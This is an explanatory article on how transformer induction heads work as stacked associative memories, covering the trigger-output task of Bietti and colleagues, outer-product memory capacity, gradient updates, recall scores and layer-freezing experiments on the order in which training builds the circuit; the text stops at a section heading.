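# Induction heads as stacked associative memories, and the order in which training builds them

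## Induction heads and the bigram task used to study them

An induction head is a small circuit inside a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind today's language models, that completes repeated patterns. When a text contains "a b" and later another "a", the circuit raises the probability that "b" comes next. It works for almost any a and b, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found it while reverse-engineering very small transformers at the AI company Anthropic, and described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The name refers to inductive reasoning, in which b having followed a once is a reason to expect it to do so again.

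The circuit is simple enough to study how training produces each piece. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) reduced it to three trained weight matrices, each of which stores pairs of vectors, and tracked how gradient descent fills them. Training fills the matrices in order from the output end of the network to the input end. Explaining this order, and determining whether it holds in less artificial networks, is harder and requires a fairly exact description of the network and the data.

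### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ from a fixed vocabulary of $N$ items (usually words and pieces of words, here single characters) and outputs a probability for every candidate next token. Inside the model each token $k$ has a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding $w_E(k)$. Each position $t$ has a vector too, the positional embedding $p_t$, because the order of the tokens would otherwise be invisible. The computation at position $t$ starts from the sum

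$$x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t .$$

Later layers add to this vector and never overwrite it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at a position the residual stream, and treat it as a communication channel: whatever one layer writes there, all later layers can read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of such networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

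$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right),$$

that is, the initial embeddings plus everything that the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) have contributed so far. Because the contributions simply add up, one can pick out a few components and the information that flows between them and study those as a unit, which is all that "circuit" means.

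Attention is the step that moves information from one position to another. An attention head has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at the current position $t$ into a query, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the stream at each position $s \le t$ into a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

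$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left((W_K x_s)^\top (W_Q x_t)\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left((W_K x_r)^\top (W_Q x_t)\right)}, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s .$$

The attention weights determine which positions the head reads from, while the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable, and the rest of this account relies heavily on that. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position independently.

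The unembedding matrix $W_U$ follows the last layer and has one row $w_U(k)$ per token $k$. The logit of token $k$ is $w_U(k)^\top x_t$, and a softmax over the logits yields the predicted probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With 65 characters, a uniform guess has a loss of $\log 65 \approx 4.17$, and a confident correct prediction has a loss close to zero.

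A transformer with no layers has logits $W_U w_E(z_t)$, which depend only on the current token. The best it can learn is therefore a table of bigram frequencies, which records how often each token follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", after which "Obama" is likely in any document. Such a probability is called a global bigram because it is the same in every sequence. An induction head makes predictions that also depend on what came earlier in the current sequence.

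### Two heads in successive layers

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, tested on a repeated string of random tokens. During the repetition, the head must attend to the token that came right after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens suit this test because statistics from ordinary text can't help predict them. On ordinary text, the same behaviour continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat".

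The circuit has two parts because such a head cannot find the right position from the initial embeddings alone. At the second "a", the head should attend to the position that holds "b". But the stream at that position starts out as $w_E(b)$ plus a positional embedding, with no information about the "a" before it. A query for "a" would therefore match the earlier "a" and miss the "b".

A head in the first layer removes the obstacle by attending from each position to the one before it and copying the token there into the current position's stream. The position of "b" then holds both the token "b" and a copy of "a" marked as its predecessor. The second-layer head forms its query from the current token and compares it with these marked copies. When the current token is "a", the query matches at the position of "b", and the head copies "b" towards the output. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition,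 since the output of one head goes into the keys of another. Strictly, the induction head is the second of the two, though researchers often use the term for the pair.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests whether the first-layer heads also make predictions of their own, using a two-layer transformer with 99.99% accuracy on an in-context task. Cutting the direct path from these heads to the output, while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. In the finished network, therefore, the first layer matters only through what it supplies to the second. Earlier in training, the same cut raised the loss, so the first-layer heads were making some cruder prediction of their own at that stage.

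### Why one layer does not suffice

One-layer models show what the cruder prediction might look like. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks amounts to a bigram table plus a collection of skip-trigrams. These are patterns of the form "A … B C", in which a head attends from B back to an earlier A and adjusts the probability of C. This allows some copying, as when a head attends from the fragment "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph".

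The three tokens in a skip-trigram cannot interact freely, however, because one factor depends on A and B (whether to attend) and another on A and C (what to predict). A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Induction requires more than skip-trigrams because the right place to attend depends on the token next to the attended one, and in a single layer the keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens.

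Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turn the intuition into a theorem. In their version of the task the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. Take a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision. If it solves the task on all sequences of length $n$, then

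$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

so the product has to grow at least in proportion to the length. An alphabet of three symbols is enough for the result, and the query, key and value maps may be any functions at all.

The proof borrows a standard fact about communication. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds an index $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, after which he must name the bit at position $i^*$. She cannot manage with fewer than $k$ bits, because two different strings would then produce the same message and Bob would be wrong about one of them. Now encode the problem as an induction task. Alice's bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$ go into the even positions. Bob's symbols go into the odd ones: a question mark just before the bit he wants, zeros elsewhere, and a final question mark at the end. If Alice has 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is

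0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?

and the correct output at the last position is the token after the earlier question mark, a 0, which is Alice's third bit.

A single attention head computes a weighted average over positions. The query at the last position always comes from a question mark, so Alice and Bob both know it, and the average splits into a part that depends only on Alice's tokens and a part that depends only on Bob's. For each head, Alice can therefore send her part as a vector of $m$ numbers and a normalising constant, which takes $hmp$ bits in total, up to a constant factor. Bob then adds his part and computes the answer. Alice's message must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least of order $n$. The argument doesn't apply to two layers, because the first layer can combine each of Alice's bits with Bob's symbol beside it.

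Two layers suffice with a constant number of heads and dimensions and precision of order $\log n$, provided that the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. The gap between one layer and two is thus exponential. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers also suffice for induction heads that match the last several tokens instead of one.

### The trigger-output task

To study how the circuit forms, Bietti and colleagues needed data in which global bigrams and in-context copying both matter and can be told apart. Ordinary text is poorly suited to this because a repeated phrase is often also a common one, so they generated synthetic sequences, one character at a time.

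The raw material is tiny Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's plays with 65 distinct characters. From it they estimated a unigram distribution $\pi_u$ (how frequent each character is) and a bigram distribution $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ (how often $j$ follows $i$). A sequence built from these two alone would be gibberish with the letter-to-letter texture of Shakespeare. The twist is a set of $K$ trigger tokens $q_1, \dots, q_K$. For each new sequence, every trigger receives an output token $o_k$, in most experiments a uniform draw from the 65 characters, and within that sequence the trigger always leads to its output token. The probability that $j$ follows $i$ in sequence $n$ is

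$$p_n(j \mid i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j \mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,} \\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k, \\ 0 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j \neq o_k. \end{cases}$$

The triggers are either fixed or random. Fixed triggers are the same characters in every sequence, generally the $K$ most frequent ones. Random triggers are sampled anew for each sequence, usually in proportion to character frequency.

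Suppose the triggers are "a" and "t", and the draw for one sequence pairs "a" with "b" and "t" with "s". With an underscore for the space, the sequence might begin as follows:

```
w h a b e _ t s o u r _ m a b l e _ t s h e
g g g n g g g n g g g g g g c g g g g c g g
```

The letter under each character shows what could be used to predict it. A "g" marks a character that can be predicted only from global frequencies, which rarely make it certain. An "n" marks the first appearance of an output token, which no model can predict because the pairing is new and any of the 65 characters was equally likely. A "c" marks a character that is fully determined, but only by the context, such as "b" after the second "a" or "s" after the second "t". Pairings can change between sequences, so a model that had memorised "a b" would be wrong in a sequence where "k" always follows "a". Bietti and colleagues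 therefore measure in-context accuracy only from the second occurrence of a trigger onwards.

The first experiment used a standard two-layer transformer and sequences of 256 characters. The transformer had 128 dimensions, one attention head per layer, and nonlinear feed-forward blocks. On the positions marked "c", the model reached over 99% accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

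The theorem of Sanford and colleagues does not explain the 55% accuracy. At length 256, the theorem requires the product $hmp$ to be at least about 128 divided by a constant, which is greater than one because Alice's message takes more than $hmp$ bits. A single head with 128 dimensions meets this requirement at one bit of precision, so the theorem does not rule such a network out. The theorem also concerns a perfect solution on every possible sequence, whereas the experiment measures average accuracy with a handful of triggers. The experiment shows that a one-layer network of ordinary size, trained in the ordinary way, did not find a good solution. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the difficulty of three-way interactions within one attention layer, the same weakness as in the "keep … in bay" example.

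Still, 55% is far above the 1.5% expected from random guessing among 65 characters. They do not analyse why. A likely reason is that a frequent trigger makes its output token appear repeatedly, so a single head could do fairly well by favouring characters that are more common in the sequence than expected, without locating the trigger.

The drop from 99% to 95% for random triggers probably has as much to do with the task as with the network. A fixed trigger "a" always calls for copying, but when triggers are random, a single earlier "a b" might come from a trigger or from an ordinary bigram, and the two cases can call for different predictions. The trained network often relied on the copied character when that character was an unlikely successor under the global bigram statistics, a sensible rule that is sometimes wrong.

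The attention patterns confirm that the two-layer models had learned the circuit. The first-layer head attended to the previous character throughout. With random triggers, the second-layer head responded to any repeated character, which is how induction heads are usually described. With fixed triggers, it responded only to the characters that had served as triggers in training. A general matching rule would not produce this selectivity, and Bietti and colleagues take it as a sign that the attention layer holds a memory of particular tokens.

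## How a weight matrix stores pairs of embeddings

If the second attention layer holds a memory of particular characters, that memory must be stored in a weight matrix. Bietti and colleagues explain how with an old construction called an associative memory, a matrix that returns a stored output vector when multiplied by the matching input vector.

Take input vectors $u_i$ and output vectors $v_j$, each with $d$ numbers. The outer product $v_j u_i^\top$ is the $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $a$, column $b$ is the $a$-th number of $v_j$ times the $b$-th number of $u_i$. A weighted sum of outer products is an associative memory:

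$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

The association score $v_j^\top W u_i$ measures how strongly $W$ links input $u_i$ to output $v_j$. If the inputs all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the outputs, every other term is zero and the score is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$. Logits and attention scores in a transformer both have this form. A logit is an output embedding times a matrix times an input, and an attention score is a key-side vector times a matrix times a query-side vector.

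*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits the sum of outer products to Kohonen, who described it in 1972. Willshaw and two co-authors had published a binary version in 1969.

### Random embeddings are nearly orthogonal

A $d$-dimensional space can hold at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) points out that analyses which assume exact orthogonality therefore cover at most $d$ stored pairs. The network that learns the trigger-output task has 65 token embeddings, 65 output embeddings and 256 positional embeddings. These 386 vectors cannot all be orthogonal in 128 dimensions.

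Random vectors are a workable substitute for orthonormal ones. Bietti and colleagues draw every entry of every embedding from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$, and in their simplified network they never train the embeddings. The squared length of such a vector is a sum of $d$ terms that average $1/d$ each, so it has mean 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$. The overlap $u_i^\top u_j$ of two different vectors is a sum of $d$ independent products, each with mean zero and variance $1/d^2$, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.09 at $d = 128$. The vectors are close enough to orthogonal for a matrix to distinguish between them, and there is no hard limit on their number.

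### Sixty-five pairs in one matrix

How close is close enough depends on how many pairs share the matrix. Suppose one stores a partner for each of the 65 characters, all with weight one, so that $W = \sum_{k=1}^{65} v_k u_k^\top$. Retrieval means multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ and picking the output with the highest association score. The score of the right output is

$$v_i^\top W u_i = \|v_i\|^2 \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq i} (v_i^\top v_k)(u_k^\top u_i),$$

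which is 1 on average. The score of a wrong output $v_j$ is

$$v_j^\top W u_i = (v_j^\top v_i)\|u_i\|^2 + \|v_j\|^2 (u_j^\top u_i) + \sum_{k \neq i,j} (v_j^\top v_k)(u_k^\top u_i),$$

which is 0 on average. To find its spread, treat the squared lengths as exactly 1. Two terms are then single overlaps, with variance $1/d$ each: the wrong output resembles the right one a little, and the input resembles the wrong output's own partner a little. The other 63 terms are products of two small overlaps and have variance $1/d^2$ each. The standard deviation of a wrong score is thus about

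$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d} + \frac{63}{d^2}} .$$

Retrieval succeeds only if the right output scores higher than all 64 wrong ones, so the largest wrong score matters more than a typical one. The largest of 64 independent Gaussian draws is, on average, about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The remaining line of the table comes from the variance of the right score, which Barnfield and colleagues compute as $4/d + (n+3)/d^2$ for $n$ pairs.

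| | $d = 16$ | $d = 47$ | $d = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of an overlap | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Right score, mean ± standard deviation | 1 ± 0.72 | 1 ± 0.34 | 1 ± 0.19 |
| Standard deviation of a wrong score | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Typical largest wrong score | 1.43 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

At 128 dimensions, the right output almost always scores highest. At 16 dimensions, some wrong output usually scores higher, so most lookups fail. Training is also easier in higher dimensions. When Bietti and colleagues trained only the output matrix of the second attention layer, it learned its pairs faster as they raised the dimension. With a tuned learning rate, 128 dimensions were enough for it to learn within a few iterations.

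At $d = 128$, the two single overlaps account for about four fifths of the variance of a wrong score, and all the other pairs together account for only a fifth. Storing more pairs would therefore do little harm at first. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that the plain sum of outer products can store a number of pairs proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, as long as no two inputs share an output. With one-hot embeddings, which are exactly orthogonal, the limit is $d$ pairs.

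Barnfield and colleagues show more precisely that, as $n$ and $d$ grow, the plain sum retrieves all $n$ pairs with high probability once $d^2$ exceeds $8\,n \log n$, and that no matrix can do so if $d^2$ is below $2\,n \log n$. The logarithm appears because each right score must beat the largest of many random wrong scores. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) describes how the best matrices close this fourfold gap. In the plain sum, the right scores vary so widely that the lowest fall below the largest wrong score, while the best matrix keeps the right scores in a narrow band just above it.

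For 65 pairs, the two formulas give about 47 and 23 dimensions, but I would not read much into either number at this size. The limit theory leaves out the single overlaps, which are comparatively negligible when $n$ is very large. At $d = 47$ they still make up most of the noise, and the table suggests that a few of the 65 lookups would fail. By contrast, Giorlandino and colleagues found that their trained matrices stored more pairs than the limit predicts, with a discrepancy that shrinks only about as fast as $1/\log n$.

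### Remapping by a random matrix

Induction requires storing "the previous character was a" at a position without confusing it with "this character is a". A fixed random matrix makes this possible. Let $W_0$ be a $d \times d$ matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$, which is a common way to initialise a network. For a given vector $u$, each entry of $W_0 u$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\|u\|^2/d$. The product is therefore statistically like a freshly drawn embedding, with length close to 1 and nearly orthogonal to $u$ and to every other embedding in the network.

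Bietti and colleagues call this a remapping. Two different inputs remain nearly orthogonal after it, so each token gets a second, distinct embedding. An attention head with random, untrained value and output matrices already writes what it reads in this remapped form. A later matrix that stores pairs for the remapped "a" will then respond to "a" as the previous token but hardly at all to "a" as the current token.

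The same calculation shows that an untrained matrix $W_0$ gives any two embeddings $u$ and $v$ an association score $v^\top W_0 u$ with mean zero and standard deviation about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it stores no particular associations. When such a matrix computes the attention scores, they are all close to zero, and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the sequence.

### Inputs that are sums

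The vectors in a residual stream are sums of several embeddings. Since a matrix acts linearly,

$$W(x_1 + x_2) = W x_1 + W x_2,$$

it looks up each component separately and returns the sum of the results. A component for which the matrix stores nothing contributes only noise. If one adds a positional embedding to the input in the 65-pair example, the standard deviation of a wrong score at $d = 128$ rises from 0.14 to about 0.18, and the lookup still works. Averages behave in the same way. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over a sequence passes on the mean of many embeddings, and the matrix returns the mean of their stored outputs.

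Linearity also means that the memory cannot choose the output for a set of inputs independently of the outputs for its members. If $W$ sends $u_i$ to $v_i$ and $u_j$ to $v_j$, then it must send $u_i + u_j$ to $v_i + v_j$, as Bietti and colleagues note. For example, take four inputs $a, b, c, d$ and two outputs $x$ and $y$, and suppose $a + c$ and $b + d$ should yield $x$, while $a + d$ and $b + c$ should yield $y$. For any input, let $f$ be the score of $x$ minus the score of $y$. Then $f(a+c)$ and $f(b+d)$ must both be positive, so their sum is positive. But $f$ is linear, so this sum equals $f(a+b+c+d) = f(a+d) + f(b+c)$, which must be negative. So no matrix $W$ satisfies all four requirements, however large the embedding dimension is.

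A weight matrix can still handle some combinations of inputs. Nichani and colleagues construct a memory for facts that links each subject to the sum of all answers about it, and each relation to the sum of all answers of that kind. When the inputs are "France" and "capital", "Paris" receives a contribution from both, while every other answer receives a contribution from at most one. The construction relies on different relations having separate sets of answers. In the four-input example, every input is compatible with both $x$ and $y$, so the two outputs tie.

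Nonlinear feed-forward blocks remove the restriction. A hidden unit can take the dot product of the input with $u_i + u_j$ and stay at zero unless the result exceeds a threshold of, say, 1.5. The unit then turns on only when both components are present, and the block can attach any output to it. Bietti and colleagues leave these nonlinearities out of their simplified network because the trigger-output task doesn't require them.

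### How a gradient step writes a memory

To explain how the pairs get into the matrix, Bietti and colleagues start with a simple classification task, predicting a token $y$ from a token $z$. The embeddings are fixed, and only the matrix $W$ between them is trained. The logit of token $k$ is $w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$. Let $p(k \mid z)$ be the true probability that $y = k$, and $\hat p_W(k \mid z)$ the model's prediction.

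The gradient of the cross-entropy loss follows from two facts. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of $k$ is the predicted probability of $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct answer. The derivative of that logit with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k) w_E(z)^\top$. Multiplying the two and averaging over the whole data distribution, as if data were unlimited, gives the population gradient in their Lemma 1:

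$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z\left[ \big(\hat p_W(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top \right].$$

Every term is an outer product of an output embedding and an input embedding. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore changes nothing but the weights of an associative memory, and it changes the weight of the pair $(z, k)$ by

$$\Delta \alpha_{zk} = \eta\, p(z)\, \big(p(k \mid z) - \hat p_W(k \mid z)\big).$$

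Suppose "u" always follows "q" and training starts from $W = 0$, so the model initially assigns probability $1/65$ to every character. The first step raises the weight of the pair (q, u) by $\eta\, p(q) \cdot \tfrac{64}{65}$ and lowers the weight of every other pair starting with "q" by $\eta\, p(q) \cdot \tfrac{1}{65}$. The updates shrink as the prediction improves. If training starts from a random $W_0$, then $W_0$ stays in the sum, but by the argument above it adds only a little noise to each score.

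The loss is convex in $W$, so gradient descent without weight decay brings the loss close to its minimum, given enough steps of a suitable size. For 65 tokens in 128 dimensions, the embeddings are linearly independent, so the gradient can be zero only if every difference $\hat p_W - p$ is zero. Small overlaps between embeddings therefore slow the learning of such a table but don't make the final result worse.

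The factor $p(z)$ means that frequent inputs enter the memory faster than rare ones. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (2024) studies this effect in a single matrix and finds that uneven token frequencies, combined with overlapping embeddings, can make training oscillate temporarily, especially when the gradient steps are large.

Lemma 2 extends the calculation to an arbitrary input vector $x$, such as a sum of embeddings. Write $P_k$ for the probability that the answer is $k$, $\mu_k = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k]$ for the average input in that case, and $\hat\mu_k = \mathbb{E}[\hat p_W(k \mid x)\, x] / P_k$ for the corresponding average weighted by the model's predictions. A descent step of size $\eta$ then changes the matrix by

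$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_k P_k\, w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \hat\mu_k)^\top .$$

The step links output $k$ to the average of the inputs that go with $k$ minus the average of those for which the model predicts $k$. Individual inputs affect the step only through these averages, and anything the two averages have in common cancels.

Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with an input that contains the answer and a distraction. The task is to predict $y$ from $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, where $y$ is a uniformly random token and $t$ a random position, independent of $y$. At $W = 0$ all predictions are $1/N$, so $\hat\mu_k$ is the overall mean input. With bars for averages over all tokens and over all positions,

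$$\mu_k - \hat\mu_k = \big(w_E(k) + \bar p\big) - \big(\bar w_E + \bar p\big) = w_E(k) - \bar w_E .$$

The positional part is gone, and one step of size $\eta$ produces

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big)^\top .$$

If $d$ is large enough to neglect overlaps, the logit of token $k$ for a new input $w_E(y) + p_t$ is $\tfrac{\eta}{N}\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\big)$ when $k = y$ and $-\tfrac{\eta}{N^2}$ otherwise. Neither value depends on the position $t$, so after a single step the correct token has the highest logit at every position, although the predicted probabilities may still be nearly uniform if $\eta$ is small.

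The cancellation depends on the answer being independent of position. If "e" tended to come early in a sequence, $\mu_e$ would give extra weight to early positional embeddings, and the same step would link those positions to "e".

Limited data produce such links by accident. With one training example per character, the step would link each character as strongly to the position where it appeared as to its own embedding. With a hundred examples per character and 256 positions, a position that coincided once with "e" would add only about a hundredth as much to the logit of "e" as the token embedding does. Bietti and colleagues call their one-step example highly idealised and leave finite dimension and finite data to later work. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) takes up that problem and derives how the performance of outer-product memories scales with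 the number of samples and parameters.

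## Recall scores and the layer-freezing experiment

Finding the order in which training fills the matrices requires measuring how much each matrix has stored partway through training. Bietti and colleagues listed the pairs each matrix should store in a working induction head and counted how many it already recalled. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because the network copies correctly only when all its matrices work, so low accuracy could mean that all of them are empty or that just one is.

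### What each matrix should contain

The count requires a network in which every trained matrix connects known vectors. Bietti and colleagues simplified their two-layer transformer accordingly. They kept one attention head per layer and left the embeddings, the unembeddings, both value matrices and the first layer's output matrix at their random initial values. They also replaced the query matrices with the identity, so that a single matrix $W_K$ in each layer determines the attention scores. Three attention matrices remain to be trained, and the following contents produce an induction head:

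$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t \ge 2} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_k w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\big)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_k w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top .$$

The previous-token memory $W_K^1$ links each position to the one before it. In "a b … a", the first-layer head copies "a" to the position of "b", and the random matrices $W_V^1$ and $W_O^1$ remap it. The matching memory $W_K^2$ turns the remapped "a" back into the ordinary embedding of "a", which matches the query at the second "a". The output memory $W_O^2$ then raises the logit for the attended "b". A fourth trained matrix, the bigram memory $W_F$, replaces the feed-forward block and can store the global bigrams.

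### Counting the pairs a matrix recalls

Let $W_* = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} v_j u_i^\top$ be one of these targets, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of intended pairs, and let $\hat W$ be the matrix at some point in training. The recall score is the share of intended pairs for which $\hat W$ gives the right output the highest association score:

$$R = \frac{\#\big\{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M} \,:\, v_j^\top \hat W u_i > v_{j'}^\top \hat W u_i \ \text{for every } j' \neq j \big\}}{|\mathcal{M}|}.$$

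The symbol $\#$ stands for the number of pairs that meet the condition in braces, and $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of all intended pairs. As an example, take an output memory for an alphabet of three characters. It should link each character to itself, and suppose that its association scores are currently these:

| | input a | input b | input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| output a | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
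| output b | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| output c | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Each column is one lookup. For input "a", the right output scores highest by a wide margin. For input "b", it scores highest by only 0.01. For input "c", the right output scores 0.50, but "a" scores higher, at 0.60. Two of the three lookups succeed, so the recall score is 2/3.

An untrained random matrix ranks the candidates in random order, so the chance level is one divided by the number of candidates. In the toy table this is 1/3. For the output and matching memories, the candidates are the 65 characters, so chance is 1/65, or 1.5%. For the previous-token memory, they are the 256 positions, so chance is 0.4%. With 65 pairs, a random matrix gets one pair right on average. If the lookups are roughly independent, it gets four or more right only about 2% of the time, so even a recall score of 10% is good evidence of learning.

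### A different measure for the bigram memory

The recall score doesn't suit the bigram memory, because a character usually has many possible successors and the memory has to reproduce their probabilities. For this matrix, Bietti and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They compare the true successor distribution $\pi_b(\cdot \mid k)$ with the distribution that $W_F$ alone would predict, and average over a set $S$ of characters:

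$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} \sum_{j} \pi_b(j \mid k) \log \frac{\pi_b(j \mid k)}{\hat\pi_F(j \mid k)}, \qquad \hat\pi_F(\cdot \mid k) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U W_F w_E(k)\big).$$

The result is the extra cross-entropy loss from predicting with the stored table instead of the true one, counting every character in $S$ equally. It is zero when the stored table is exactly right.

Suppose a character has three possible successors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A memory that predicts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would pass a recall test because it gives the most likely successor the highest probability. But its KL divergence is 0.52, compared with only 0.07 for a memory that has learned nothing and predicts 1/3 for each. Only the KL measure reflects that the first memory's predictions are worse.

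### Freezing matrices for 300 iterations

Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices at their random initial values while training the others, to test whether a later matrix depends on the earlier one or only learns more slowly. Plotting the recall scores during ordinary training would show which matrix learns its associations first, but it would not distinguish between these two explanations.

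The experiment omitted the bigram memory and computed the loss only on output tokens from each trigger's second occurrence onward, so that global bigrams didn't compete with in-context copying. Each sequence had 256 characters and five random triggers, the embeddings had 128 dimensions, and each batch had 512 sequences. The chosen matrices stayed frozen until iteration 300. By then the network had trained on about 150,000 sequences, or 39 million characters, so a lack of data alone would not explain a matrix that had learned nothing.

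When the output memory was frozen, the two key-query matrices learned nothing. Attending to the right position does not help while the output matrix turns whatever the head reads into noise. The gradient formula for the matching memory, two sections below, makes this precise for that matrix.

In the reverse arrangement, with both key-query matrices frozen, the output memory learned its pairs by itself, but the network's accuracy remained poor. A random key-query matrix spreads attention almost evenly over the sequence, so the output memory receives an average of all the characters so far. If it has stored every pair with equal weight, each character's logit is proportional to how often that character has appeared. The network then predicts the most common character so far, often a space, regardless of the current trigger. Training can adjust the weights to lower the logit for a space, but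 the average contains no information about which of the five output tokens belongs to which trigger. The output memory can therefore have full recall while the network mostly predicts the wrong character.

The difference between the two key-query matrices was smaller. The matching memory was easier to learn with the previous-token memory frozen than the other way around. Training both together worked better still, and Bietti and colleagues suggest this may be because progress in one layer improves the signal for the other. They conclude that the circuit forms from the top down, starting with the output memory and ending with the previous-token memory.

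The evidence that the output memory learns first is considerably stronger than the evidence for the order of the other two. The output memory can learn without the key-query matrices, but they cannot learn without it, at least within 300 iterations, so any training run of this kind has to begin with the output memory. The key-query matrices differ only in how easily they learn, and the benefit of training them together suggests that their learning overlaps in time. Freezing also creates a situation that never occurs in ordinary training, because the matching memory ordinarily starts to change while the previous-token memory is changing too.

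*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses the opposite intervention to freezing. It supplies part of the circuit in finished form by clamping activations, which means overwriting them with the correct values from the first iteration onwards. With copying supplied, a two-layer network still learned to match, after a short plateau. The key-query matrices evidently need a working output step, but that step does not have to be learning at the same time, a point that freezing leaves open. With matching supplied, the network also learned to copy. The network classified images from two labelled examples, so the agreement between the two experiments does not depend on the character task. The clamping results concern only what matching and copying need from each other, not which key-query matrix comes first.

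### Learning that accuracy hides

Progress measures are numbers that can be used to detect learning before performance improves. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, credit the idea to Barak and co-authors (2022) and ask for measures that change before a sudden improvement, vary more smoothly than it does, and have a causal link to it. The recall score of the output memory clearly meets the first condition, since it rises while accuracy is still poor. The freezing experiment provides the causal link, which recall curves from an ordinary training run could not provide.

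Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113 from 30% of all possible sums. The network fits these examples early in training, but gets the remaining sums wrong until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The researchers found that the trained network adds numbers using sine and cosine waves at five frequencies, then tracked two measures based on these frequencies over the course of training. The restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the logits. The excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed.

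From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat while the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall. The network was coming to rely on the five frequencies, so the general method was forming long before the test loss reflected it. During the plateau in the copying task, part of the mechanism is likewise in place before performance reflects it. There, the output memory does not yet have an attention pattern that gives it the right input, whereas in modular addition the network still had to remove a memorised solution that competed with the general one.

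Both of Nanda's measures are losses of the whole network after altering its output, so they depend on how strongly the mechanism affects predictions. A recall score is computed from one matrix and a list of embeddings, without running the network. This makes it more useful for establishing the order in which training builds the matrices, but it does not show whether the network uses what a matrix has stored.

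### Scores based on attention patterns

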